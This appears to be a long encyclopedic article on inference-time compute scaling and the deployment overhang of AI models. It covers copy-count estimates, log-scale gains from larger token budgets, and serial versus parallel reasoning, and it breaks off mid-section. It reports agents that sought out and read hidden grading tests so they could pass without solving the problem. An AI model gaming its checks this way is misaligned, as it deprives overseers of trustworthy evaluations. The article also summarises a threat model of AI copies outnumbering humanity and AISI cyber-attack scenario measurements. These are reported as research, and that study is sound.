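# Inference-time compute scaling and the deployment overhang

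## Reasoning models, copies and the deployment overhang

A deployment overhang is the stock of computer chips that lets a developer run a newly trained artificial-intelligence model at very large scale as soon as training ends. Leading models are commonly trained on tens of thousands of specialised chips, while *Train once, deploy many*, from the AI-trends research group Epoch AI, estimates that running a single copy takes only a few dozen. A developer that has just finished training therefore already controls the hardware to run a great many copies. Since late 2024, developers have also been improving finished models by using more computation on each task. This makes each copy more expensive to run, and researchers disagree about how it affects the overhang.

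### Tokens, weights and compute

Reasoning models are large language models, which continue a text one token at a time. A token is about three quarters of an English word, and companies measure and price a model's work in tokens. A model's output depends on its weights, the numbers (up to a trillion or more in the largest models) that the developer adjusts during training. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model.

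Compute means computation, usually measured in FLOPs, each of which is one multiplication or addition. Training compute is what a developer uses once to make a model, and inference compute is what someone uses each time the model runs. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), by the Oxford University researcher Toby Ord, divides training into two stages. Pre-training teaches the model to predict the next token in large amounts of text, and post-training then refines it, for instance by rewarding good answers. Deployment, when people use the model, comes after both. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, Ord compared pre-training to sending an employee through school and university, and inference to the time that employee spends on the job.

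Inference has two steps, as Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains. First the chips process the whole input at once and store a working record of it in memory. Then they produce the output one token at a time, consulting that record and adding to it with each new token. Each token takes roughly two FLOP for each weight in use. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* guesses that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, uses 50 to 300 billion weights at a time, which works out to 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token.

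### What a reasoning model does with the extra compute

The amount of computation a model does per token barely depends on how hard the question is. A model that must answer a difficult sum in its first few tokens gets only a few tokens' worth of computation. If it writes out its working first, called a chain of thought, the computation grows with the length of the working. The model produces each step from text that includes the earlier ones, so it can build on an earlier result, check it, or drop it and start again.

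At first people got this behaviour by asking for it in the prompt. *Chain of thought* prompts requested intermediate steps, and other methods had the model explore a branching tree of possible steps and backtrack from bad ones. Developers then began training models to do it. According to *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026), reasoning models keep their thinking tokens separate from their answer tokens, and developers train them further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and its weights are adjusted to make the successful attempts more likely. For R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the reward went to correct final answers, so developers needed a way to check the answers but did not have to specify in advance what good reasoning looks like.

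Reasoning can be expensive, and it often accounts for most of what a user pays. Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) note in *The Reasoning Tax* that a reasoning model may generate orders of magnitude more tokens, counting both reasoning and answer tokens, than an ordinary model on the same test.

A system can use more inference compute by generating a longer chain of reasoning or by making many attempts at the same problem and picking among them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) measures inference scaling, the practice of raising performance by using more inference compute, in tokens generated or reasoning paths explored. It reports that the gains depend on the task and on how the system searches and checks its answers. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it published a chart of mathematics scores rising with both training and inference compute.

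### From chips to copies

An overhang is a gap between what existing resources would permit and what anyone is yet doing with them, which a single event can close quickly. Zach Stein-Perlman's *Taboo "compute overhang"* (2023) found no agreed definition of either "compute overhang" or "hardware overhang" in AI. Stein-Perlman asked friends what "hardware overhang" meant and got different answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists, which Stein-Perlman considered a useless concept because it depends entirely on how good the methods are. *Hardware overhang*, an entry on the site of the forecasting group AI Impacts, gives a more workable definition, in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time anyone develops the software for them. If so, others would soon follow the first powerful system. If the software instead arrives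 while the hardware to run it is still expensive, the first powerful AI systems would stay rare.

The deployment overhang is narrower, because it concerns one trained model and the chips available to run it. Its size comes from a division:

**copies = fleet capacity ÷ compute per copy**

Fleet capacity is how much inference the chips can do per second. Compute per copy is how much one running instance needs per second to do one worker's share of tasks. Both can be measured in FLOP or in tokens, as long as they use the same unit.

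A hypothetical fleet that produces 100 million tokens a second can run 2 million copies at 50 tokens a second each. Both rates are plausible. Epoch AI estimates that Google was producing around 130 million output tokens a second in 2026, and it assumes in its modelling that users expect at least 35 a second. A copy here is a stream of work, and many streams share one loaded set of weights. In Epoch AI's idealised calculation, a single rack of 72 chips reaches full throughput at about 870 simultaneous users.

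Both numbers in the division are hard to pin down. Fleet capacity depends on the workload as well as the chips. Epoch AI estimated what the world's stock of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at the end of 2025 could produce if all of them ran Kimi K2.6, an openly available Chinese model with a trillion weights. For requests with 8,000 tokens of input, the chips could produce 20 billion output tokens a second. For requests with 128,000 tokens of input, the kind that AI agents make on long tasks, they could produce 500 million, forty times less, because every copy must store and read its own record of everything so far. If the illustrative fleet's 100 million tokens applied to short requests, the same drop would leave it with 50,000 copies.

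People had argued over this before reasoning models arrived. devrandom's 2024 post *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* estimated how many copies of Meta's Llama 3, in its 70-billion-weight version, could run on the cluster that trained it. Meta used about 24,000 chips, each of which could generate some 2,000 tokens a second. At 40 tokens a second for each copy, the cluster could run 1.2 million copies. One commenter agreed with the direction of the argument but objected that chips run out of memory before arithmetic capacity, and that a far larger model with long contexts could need millions of chips to run a million copies.

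The other difficulty is deciding how many tokens a day count as one worker. Epoch AI estimated this in two ways in October 2025. The first uses the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The second uses software tasks that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had timed on people. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, so a human working day corresponds to 0.8 to 8 million tokens. A copy producing 50 tokens a second around the clock writes 4.3 million tokens a day, which equals eighteen workers by the first estimate and about one by the middle of the second range.

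### The estimates that made the idea famous

The best-known figure comes from Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). Karnofsky wrote that whoever creates the first human-level AI system could use the computing power it took to create it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. In a footnote, Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10^30 FLOP and that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second. The training compute could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or a little over 300 million years, which is equivalent to running 300 million copies for a year. That would be 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky argued that AI systems no cleverer than people could still outnumber them and have more resources than they do.

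Both inputs come from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimated the compute needs of advanced AI partly by comparison with the brain. Karnofsky chose values that assume an early arrival, around 2036. The number of copies depends heavily on these values. A training run of 10^30 FLOP is ten thousand times the roughly 10^26 that, according to Ord, xAI used for post-training Grok 4 in 2025. Using 10^26 instead, with the same compute per copy, gives about 30,000 copies running for a year.

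Karnofsky's figure is also a total amount of compute, so the number of copies that could run at once depends on how long the training run lasted. If it lasted a year, the same chips could run about 300 million copies at once. If it lasted three months, there must have been four times as many chips, and they could run well over a billion. In practice the number would be lower, since chips rarely work at full efficiency when they generate text one token at a time. For inference in 2025, Epoch AI assumed that chips achieve 5 to 30% of their rated speed.

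Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave the other much-quoted estimate in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He described a "powerful AI" that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most fields, and wrote that the resources used to train it could run "millions of instances of it". He tied the number to the size of computing clusters expected by about 2027 but showed no calculation. The copies could work on unrelated tasks or together, and he called them collectively a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he repeated his definition of powerful AI unchanged and asked readers to picture a country of 50 million such geniuses.

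Amodei's figure of millions of instances is closer to Karnofsky's several hundred million than it looks, because the two count different things. Amodei's instances would take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, a range Amodei based on how fast models of the time could read and write a page. A few million instances at that pace would do the work of tens or hundreds of millions of people at ordinary speed.

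Both numbers describe systems that did not exist at the time. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for OpenAI is closer to describing a real one. Epoch AI estimated that the company had the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models, and that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two measures of a worker's day gave around 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to 300 million, so even the order of magnitude is uncertain. The count covers only tasks that GPT-5 could already do. Dividing the same chips' computing power by an estimate of the brain's, 10^15 FLOP a second, would have given about 100,000.

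### Two places to spend inference compute

Whether inference scaling changes the number of copies depends on where a developer spends the extra compute. Ord distinguishes inference-at-deployment, the compute used to serve a user's request, from inference-during-training, in which a developer lets a model work at length on many problems and then uses its outputs as training data. Ord writes that reports suggest OpenAI made its o3 model partly this way, from many runs of o1.

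The first kind of spending recurs with every task, so it adds directly to compute per copy. A developer pays for the second kind once, as part of the cost of making the next model. Some of the benefit ends up in that model's weights, and using it adds little or nothing to the cost of each later task. One example is distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger or more expensive system so that it gives similar answers more cheaply.

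Training compute and inference compute can also substitute for each other, and Epoch AI has roughly estimated the rate. Suppose that doubling inference compute I doubles output, because it runs twice as many copies, and that multiplying I by 10^c makes up for a tenfold cut in training compute T. Output is then proportional to I × T^c. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty, and that the substitution works over only a few factors of ten. If c is 1, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs ten times the inference compute to do the same work, so a fixed amount of inference compute completes a tenth as many tasks.

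In the illustrative fleet, if every task needs 100 times more compute because the developer got the model's ability from long reasoning instead of a bigger training run, the 2 million copies become 20,000. Ord thinks this would soften the impact of the first very capable models. But the same chips could also give one problem 100 times the usual compute, or far more. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on how governments might regulate inference, notes that developers already draw out extra capability at run time, at costs sometimes comparable to a small training run. A finished model may therefore have abilities that nobody sees at ordinary budgets. The gap between its usual performance and its performance at the largest budget someone could give it can be called a run-time overhang. It remains unclear whether needing 100 times more compute per task removes the overhang or makes the ability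 to spend that much a new source of surprise.

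## What extra inference compute buys

A fleet that uses more compute on each task can run fewer copies, so whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the extra compute improves results. In most tests, a model's success rate rises roughly with the logarithm of its inference compute, so each tenfold increase adds about the same number of percentage points, until the success rate levels off and more compute adds almost nothing.

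### Equal gains at ten times the price

On the rising part of the curve, a simple formula gives the success rate S at a budget of B tokens:

**S(B) = S₀ + g × log₁₀(B ÷ B₀)**

Suppose a model's success rate S₀ is 30% at a starting budget B₀ of 1 million tokens per task, and it gains g = 10 percentage points with each tenfold increase in budget. If tokens cost $2 per million, the model solves 40% of tasks at $20 a task, 50% at $200 and 60% at $2,000. Going from $20 to $200 costs an extra $180 on every task and solves one more task in ten, so each additional success costs $1,800. Going from $200 to $2,000, each additional success costs $18,000.

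Charts of these results usually put compute on a logarithmic axis, where each step to the right multiplies it by ten, so the curve looks like a steady climb. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord warned that this axis makes the progress look more impressive than it is. He wrote that exponentially rising resource use is a typical sign of brute force, which means trying the same basic approach again and again.

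Repeated attempts also help to explain the shape of the curve. If one attempt solves a task with probability p, then n independent attempts include at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, ten attempts give about a 10% chance, 100 attempts give 63%, and 500 give 99%. When p is 0.1%, the same chances take about ten times as many attempts. Each task therefore goes from nearly hopeless to nearly certain over a different range of attempts. If task difficulties in a test are spread evenly over many factors of ten, each tenfold increase in the budget puts roughly the same number of new tasks within reach.

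Ord compared OpenAI's o1 chart with *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 experiment that ran models up to thousands of times on the same problems and kept the best answers. Its accuracy curves also look straight between about 20% and 80%. Ord guessed that o1 does better than brute force but could not tell from the chart. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) also derives accuracy that rises with the logarithm of compute, but without assuming blind repetition. It models reasoning as a partly random walk through a network of learned skills.

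A curve flattens near the top because no score can exceed 100%. It can also flatten much lower, when the remaining tasks are beyond the model. If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is effectively zero, more attempts won't help. This limits what even a very large fleet of copies of a finished model could do.

### From board games to o3

The trade-off between training and inference appeared in game-playing programs years before it appeared in language models. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, was far stronger when it searched ahead than when its neural network chose moves unaided. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much search improves play. Jones trained about 200 models to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board, and rated them by having them play each other. On the largest board, Jones varied the number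 of positions the trained models searched before each move, from 1 to 512.

A model's strength followed an S-shaped curve as its search budget grew. Each tenfold increase in training compute let Jones cut search about 15-fold without losing strength. Jones was surprised that the two could replace each other so easily, and suggested that this is because search only has to find a good move in the current position, whereas training has to improve play in every position.

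In 2023 Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI looked for similar trade-offs between training and inference compute elsewhere, including in language models. They examined five techniques, among them removing weights from a trained model, sampling many answers and prompting for a chain of thought. As a rule of thumb, each technique cut either training or inference compute by about a factor of ten and raised the other by somewhat more. They expected combinations to save a factor of 100 to 1,000 at most, except where checking an answer takes little compute. In an early description of a run-time overhang, they also predicted that companies would sell versions tuned to run cheaply, while much more capable versions that used more inference compute would not be available at scale.

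OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) made inference scaling famous with a chart of o1's accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American school students, against compute on a logarithmic axis. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* reports Ord's reading of the chart, in which 100 times more inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to about 80%, a steep gain of about 30 points per tenfold increase. Epoch AI cautions that this reading relies on a few dots and an axis without numbers.

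OpenAI also combined o1's own reasoning with many separate answers per problem. One answer per problem scored 74%, and the most common of 64 answers scored 83%, a gain of only about 5 points per tenfold increase in the number of answers. Ranking 1,000 answers with a learned scoring program raised the score to 93%. The longer reasoning was slow as well as expensive. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results* reports that o1 took 70 hours on 400 puzzles that the ordinary model GPT-4o finished in 30 minutes.

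ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy and earlier language models mostly failed. In December 2024 it tested a preview of o3, the successor to o1, at two compute budgets. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 solved 75.7% of the puzzles when it made 6 attempts at each and 87.5% when it made 1,024. The larger run used about 172 times the compute, so each tenfold increase added around 5 points on average. Ord put the larger run's cost at about $3,000 a puzzle. ARC Prize has since repriced it at $4,560, compared with $26 for the smaller run and roughly $5 for a person.

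Ord argued that the jump from 32% for o1 to 88% for o3 was partly due to higher spending, because nobody had tested the two models at the same budget. OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on some of the public puzzles. Ord estimated that better algorithms and cheaper chips together cut costs about fourfold a year, so a thousandfold reduction would take about five years.

About a year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 beat o3's score for about $12 a puzzle, around 1/390 of o3's cost, largely because it needed far fewer parallel attempts. At Ord's rate, that drop in cost would have taken more than four years. In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which has only 27 billion weights, matched o3's 87.5%. By November, the leading models were scoring 98.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

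### What larger budgets achieve now

The most systematic measurements come from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The study tests six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, with the same simple set-up on five benchmarks covering software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. For two cybersecurity benchmarks, it reuses earlier AISI results from an overlapping group of models.

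On the five main benchmarks, each model had 5 to 30 million tokens per run, counting both those it read and those it wrote. This was ten to a thousand times the benchmarks' defaults. When a model's working record grew past 130,000 tokens, the model summarised its earlier work and continued from the summary. It could submit up to 999 answers. In half the runs it received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other half it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved.

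The table shows the models' average gain beyond the largest budget that published evaluations typically use. The last column divides this gain by the number of tenfold steps between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
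| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores rose by only 1.3 points, but the budget rose by less than half, and all six models were still improving when they ran out of tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling the budget added almost nothing on average, although four of the six models were still gaining at least a point per tenfold increase in budget, either with feedback, without it, or both. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Most of that gain therefore falls within the range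 of budgets that published tests already cover.

On HealthBench, every model levelled off within 16,000 tokens. The FrontierMath figure is much less certain, since it rests on 12 problems and the gain varied so much that McFadyen and colleagues report it as 11.7 plus or minus 11.0. Their scoring is also generous, because a run counts as a success if any submitted answer was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks.

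AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated networks, one with 32 steps and one with 7. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau, and required no particular technical skill from the operator.

The later study by McFadyen and colleagues qualifies this. Of five models on the 32-step network, three were still improving near 100 million tokens. The oldest had stalled at a low level, and the newest, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, had levelled off after completing most of the steps. On a separate set of 71 short cybersecurity tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

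A pass-or-fail test also doesn't show progress on work that has no final answer, such as making a program run faster. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) measured such progress on 14 open-ended problems in algorithms, machine learning and chip programming. They gave four commercial coding agents up to 100 million tokens a session and used Elo, the chess rating system, to rate the best solution found within each token budget.

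For comparison, they calculated how fast performance would improve with more independent attempts. If one side makes n attempts and the other makes m, and all of them are equally likely to be the best, the side with n attempts wins with probability n ÷ (n + m). Those odds of n to m correspond to an Elo gap of 400 × log₁₀(n ÷ m), so making ten times as many attempts gains 400 points, whatever the task. Jones had found a similar pattern in Hex, where a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two games in three.

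All four agents improved throughout. At small budgets, several gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase, so their earlier work was helping them. By 100 million tokens, all four had fallen below that rate on the combined results and would have done better to start afresh than to continue. In a set of programming contests, by contrast, the best human contestants kept improving for days and overtook both of the agents they were compared with. Liu and colleagues attribute this to people learning about a problem as they work on it.

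How an agent manages its memory affects where it stalls. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) also reports a plateau for longer runs in ten leading models, but its experiments did not use methods that compress the working record. McFadyen and colleagues used one, and many of their curves kept rising. A measured plateau depends on both the model and its set-up, and a better set-up may move it.

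### Which tasks repay the compute

Extra compute helps most when the model can check whether it has succeeded. An agent writing code, for example, can run tests, read the errors and try again. AISI observed the strongest gains in code, cybersecurity and mathematics, where such checks exist, and suggests that gains are weaker where feedback is missing, late or unreliable.

Humanity's Last Exam gives a cleaner test because McFadyen and colleagues gave models the same questions with and without feedback. Allowing more than one answer raised the success rate by 25 points when models learned whether each answer was correct, and by 9 points when they did not. Most of the benefit therefore came from feedback that a user with an open question would not have. Medical advice is even harder to check, which may partly explain why scores on HealthBench leveled off so early, although McFadyen and colleagues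 also suspect that its questions depend on knowledge a model either has or lacks.

OpenAI's results with o1 show how much a reliable checker can help. A version of the model that OpenAI had trained further on programming scored 213 points on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the usual limit of 50 submissions per problem. Given 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. It needed no strategy for choosing among its programs because the judge tested them all. Villalobos and Atkinson had estimated that in tasks with such a checker, a million times more inference compute could make up for a thousand times less training compute. They thought few economically important tasks would qualify, and named hacking and chip design as possible exceptions.

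Tasks with many steps also need a minimum number of tokens. For 289 software and cybersecurity tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled person needs with the fewest tokens any model had used to solve the task. As a rough guide, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour's task takes millions and a week's work takes billions. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which makes a model look worse at long work than it is. No model completed the 32-step network with fewer than 30 million tokens.

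The same comparison helps explain why the logarithmic curve is less discouraging than it looks. A tenfold increase in inference compute may add only ten points to a benchmark score, but the newly solved tasks tend to be several times longer than those solved before. Whether the extra compute is worth the price depends on the value of these longer tasks.

### How much inference replaces training

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, August 2026) revisits the exchange rate between training and inference compute, which matters in practice because some laws and treaty proposals regulate models by their training compute. Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow with the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), grouped models into bands by training compute and their runs into bands by inference tokens, then averaged the ten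 best scores in each combination.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, models trained with around 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 inference tokens to reach 70%, while models trained with a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million. That is a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, rather than the 1.4 orders of magnitude Ruiloba Portilla reports, and it almost matches Jones's result for Hex. The difference in inference compute is probably smaller, because models trained with less compute tend to be smaller and use less compute per token.

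These comparisons are between different companies' models, which also differ in age and training methods, so the agreement with Jones may be partly luck. Still, the estimates fall in a fairly narrow range. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord summarised the earlier work as showing that ten times more inference is equivalent to roughly three to ten times more pre-training. By that estimate, making up for a tenfold cut in training takes roughly 10 to 100 times more inference. With a factor of 14, a fleet running a model trained with a tenth of the compute would complete one-fourteenth as many tasks at the same quality. Epoch AI's rougher assumption, described earlier, gives one-tenth.

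The rate holds only on the rising part of the curve. In every half-year of releases that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens, and the run that used the most tokens often did not score highest. Past that point, a developer needs a better model to get a better result.

The rate also varies by task. OpenAI released two open models on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and used about nine times more compute to train the larger one. The larger model scored higher at every inference budget on all the benchmarks Ruiloba Portilla compared. On SciCode, which tests scientific programming, it gained about five times more than the smaller model from each extra token, but on tau2-bench the smaller model gained more. The larger model's advantage generally grew on harder benchmarks. These rates are approximate because each model has only three reasoning settings.

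### Why a better model moves the whole curve

The probability of solving a task in one attempt again explains why. If training raises that probability from 0.1% to 1%, the model needs a tenth as many attempts, and the curve shifts left by a factor of ten. If training raises it from zero to above zero, the model can solve a task that no number of attempts would have solved before, and the plateau rises. Ord considered a higher plateau or a steeper slope better evidence of progress than a shift to the left, which only reduces the compute needed for the same results.

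Recent models show more of the change that Ord valued. McFadyen and colleagues compared successive generations on six benchmarks. Newer models could solve more of the tasks on all six, especially the harder ones on several. They solved the tasks within their reach more consistently on five, but used fewer tokens on only four. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores levelled off early, while those of later models mostly kept improving. Ruiloba Portilla's data also show that newer models score higher at any given budget and can usually make use of more tokens before levelling off, but the slope does not steepen consistently.

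AISI measured how a larger token budget changes time horizons on its short cybersecurity tasks. It used a stricter version of the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to about 14, and that of another recent model from 40 minutes to 4 hours. The gap between newer and older models was wider at the larger budget, so progress over the past year looked about 60% steeper than at 2.5 million tokens.

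So the run-time overhang has been growing as models improve, at least on tasks like these. Judging the best models by their results at 2.5 million tokens would have underestimated the length of task they could handle by a factor of seven. Handling the longer tasks took twenty times more tokens but no new training. AISI also mentions a test by Epoch AI in which a recent model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing software. The work would take a human engineer weeks, and earlier models had not made the same progress on it. But AISI found that newer models did worse than the ones they replaced on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

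## Serial and parallel compute on one problem

How much compute a problem can use depends on whether the work has to happen in order. Serial compute runs steps that each depend on the one before, such as the successive tokens of a chain of thought. Parallel compute runs steps that can happen at the same time on different chips, such as a thousand separate attempts at one puzzle. A developer with more chips can run more attempts at once, but a single chain of thought grows only as fast as the model generates tokens.

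The illustrative fleet described earlier can run 2 million copies, so one chain uses a two-millionth of its capacity. The fleet produces as much text in less than a twentieth of a second as that chain writes in a full day. To use the whole fleet on the same problem, its owner has to find 2 million things for the copies to do at once.

### Many attempts at the same problem

The simplest option is to have every copy try the whole problem. By the formula given earlier, n independent attempts that each succeed with probability p have a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of at least one success. For small p, a 95% chance of at least one success requires about 3 ÷ p attempts, or 300 when p is 1%. Two million copies making one attempt each would probably solve a problem on which p is only 1.5 in a million. Someone who ran the model on that problem a few hundred times would almost certainly see only failures.

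The attempts use the same number of tokens whether one copy makes them one after another or 300 copies make them at once, and only the waiting time differs.

The formula counts a problem as solved once any attempt is right, but the user still has to pick out that attempt. Suppose p is 0.1% and an automatic checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 attempts, about 100 are right, and the checker accepts those along with about 999 wrong ones, so about 9% of the accepted answers are right. Ten times as many attempts would produce about ten times as many of each, so the share would stay the same.

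A better checker would raise the share of accepted answers that are right. If it accepted only one in 10,000 wrong answers, that share would be about 91%. Requiring two checkers with 1% error rates to accept an answer would work equally well if their mistakes were unrelated, but two copies of the same model probably make many of the same mistakes. Formal proofs can benefit from so much parallel compute in large part because a program verifies every step.

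Agents can also undermine a checker. In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) had teams of coding agents write programs that hidden tests then graded. No prompt told the agents to look for the tests, but some teams found and read them. The researchers then replaced the hidden files with decoys, and agents still tried to reach the tests in four-fifths of 244 further trials. An agent that has read the tests can pass them without solving the problem, which raises the rate of false acceptances.

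### When every copy fails the same way

Copies of a model share the same weights, so given the same prompt they differ only in the random choices made in generating text, and their failures can be closely related. Suppose a model solves 1% of a set of problems on the first try. It may have a 1% chance on each problem, in which case 300 attempts at each will solve about 95% of them. The same first-try score would result if the model always solved one problem in 100 and never solved the others, and then 300 attempts would still solve 1%.

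Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking*, measured how small models behave between these extremes. They took four models with 4 to 8 billion weights and seven sets of questions, collected 256 answers to each question, and used them to estimate accuracy for every number of attempts up to 128. They chose the final answer in three ways: by majority vote, with a model that scores answers, and with a perfect checker.

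Each question has a smallest number of attempts that gives its best accuracy. On average, this number was lower than the number that worked best for the whole set in 79 of the 84 combinations of model, question set and selection method, and less than half of it in 78. This was also true with the ideal checker, so bad voting does not explain the difference.

Most questions fell into four groups. The model got some right from the first attempt and some wrong at every budget. Accuracy on a third group rose towards 100% with more attempts, and these questions produced most of the gain from extra compute. Accuracy on a fourth group fell towards zero, which can happen when the model's most common answer is wrong. If 30% of attempts give the right answer and 40% give the same wrong one, a majority vote among 1,000 attempts is almost always wrong.

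For the questions that stayed wrong, p may still have been above zero. A question with no right answer in 256 attempts could have a p of around 1%, in which case 300 more attempts would usually produce a right answer. A fleet could make millions more attempts than this experiment did. Past some point, though, the only way to find out whether p is tiny or zero is to run the attempts.

### Long chains that voting cannot replace

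Independent attempts work badly when a task has many steps that must all be right. If each step succeeds with probability q, a chain of t steps succeeds with probability qᵗ, assuming nobody corrects mistakes along the way. At 99% accuracy per step, a chain of 69 steps succeeds about half the time, and a chain of 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. Raising the accuracy of each step to 99.9% reduces the average number of attempts needed for the 1,000-step chain to fewer than three, so a small improvement in reliability can help as much as running thousands of copies.

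Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a task that requires almost no planning. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each five-letter word, then a list of words, and asked for a running total. Each round added only one number, but without writing out any working, the best of the small models tested fell below 50% accuracy within 15 rounds.

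They then compared two ways of spending the same number of tokens on Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion weights. One version wrote a chain of thought, and the other gave many direct answers at each round and took the most common. Voting did only slightly better than a single direct answer, far worse than the chain of thought, and worse than a larger model that answered directly. However many direct answers were collected, each one still had to do the retrieval and the addition without writing out any steps.

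Longer reasoning helped far more. DeepSeek's V3 could not reliably add four numbers without writing out its steps, while R1, the reasoning model built on it, could add more than 100. GPT-5 added 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and the next best model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 432.

Adding a list of numbers is an imperfect test of serial reasoning, because in theory a model could learn to do it in parallel internally. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, which computer scientists generally believe cannot be shortened by working in parallel. No model could multiply even two matrices without writing out its working, and reasoning again helped a great deal. The comparison with voting is weaker evidence, since it covers one small model and an artificial task.

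Parallel copies can help with a long chain if something reliable checks each step. With 99% accuracy per step and a perfect check, a 1,000-step chain needs about 1,010 steps in total, because the model repeats only the steps that fail. A model's check of its own work is less reliable. When Sinha and colleagues had models recheck their running totals, the Gemma models improved at first but ran out of tokens sooner, and Qwen reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

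### Long chains that get stuck

Results on competition mathematics are nearly the opposite. In *ParaThinker*, Wen, Su and colleagues (2025) trained two small models, which other developers had distilled from R1, to reason along several separate paths at once. The model starts each path with its own special token and generates it without access to the others. When the first path finishes, the model stops them all, reads everything written so far and writes one answer. The table shows average scores on four mathematics tests.

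| Method | Total tokens allowed | 1.5-billion-weight model | 7-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | 16,000 | 49.2% | 67.4% |
| One chain | 128,000 | 49.8% | 68.9% |
| Eight chains, majority vote | 128,000 | 60.4% | 76.4% |
| Eight chains, merged by ParaThinker | 128,000 | 63.2% | 77.0% |

Letting one chain run eight times longer added about one point. Using the same number of tokens for eight parallel chains added about ten points for the smaller model and eight for the larger, and a simple vote among the chains' answers achieved most of that gain. ParaThinker's merging step may matter more for essays or programs, where there is no single final answer to vote on, but Wen and colleagues did not test it on those tasks.

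They attribute the plateau in single chains to "tunnel vision", meaning that a model's first few steps commit it to an approach it rarely abandons. To test this, they had the model continue from the openings of failed solutions, up to 1,600 tokens long. The model recovered less often when the flawed opening was longer.

Forcing a model to keep reasoning can even make it less accurate. *Thinking Long, but Short* (Metel, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method that replaces the model's signal to stop with the word "Wait", so that it reconsiders. Accuracy rises for a few rounds, then falls as the model starts to repeat itself. The paper's remedy removes all but the shortest of the earlier reconsiderations from the model's working record, because models tend to write more when they have gone wrong.

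*Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati and colleagues, September 2026) gives the most detailed account of how serial reasoning gets stuck. It examines three ways of building on earlier answers. The model either summarises its last answer and tries again, criticises its last answer and revises it, or keeps a pool of twelve answers and writes new ones after reading several of them. Each method was tried with three models on three sets of mathematics problems and reasoning games.

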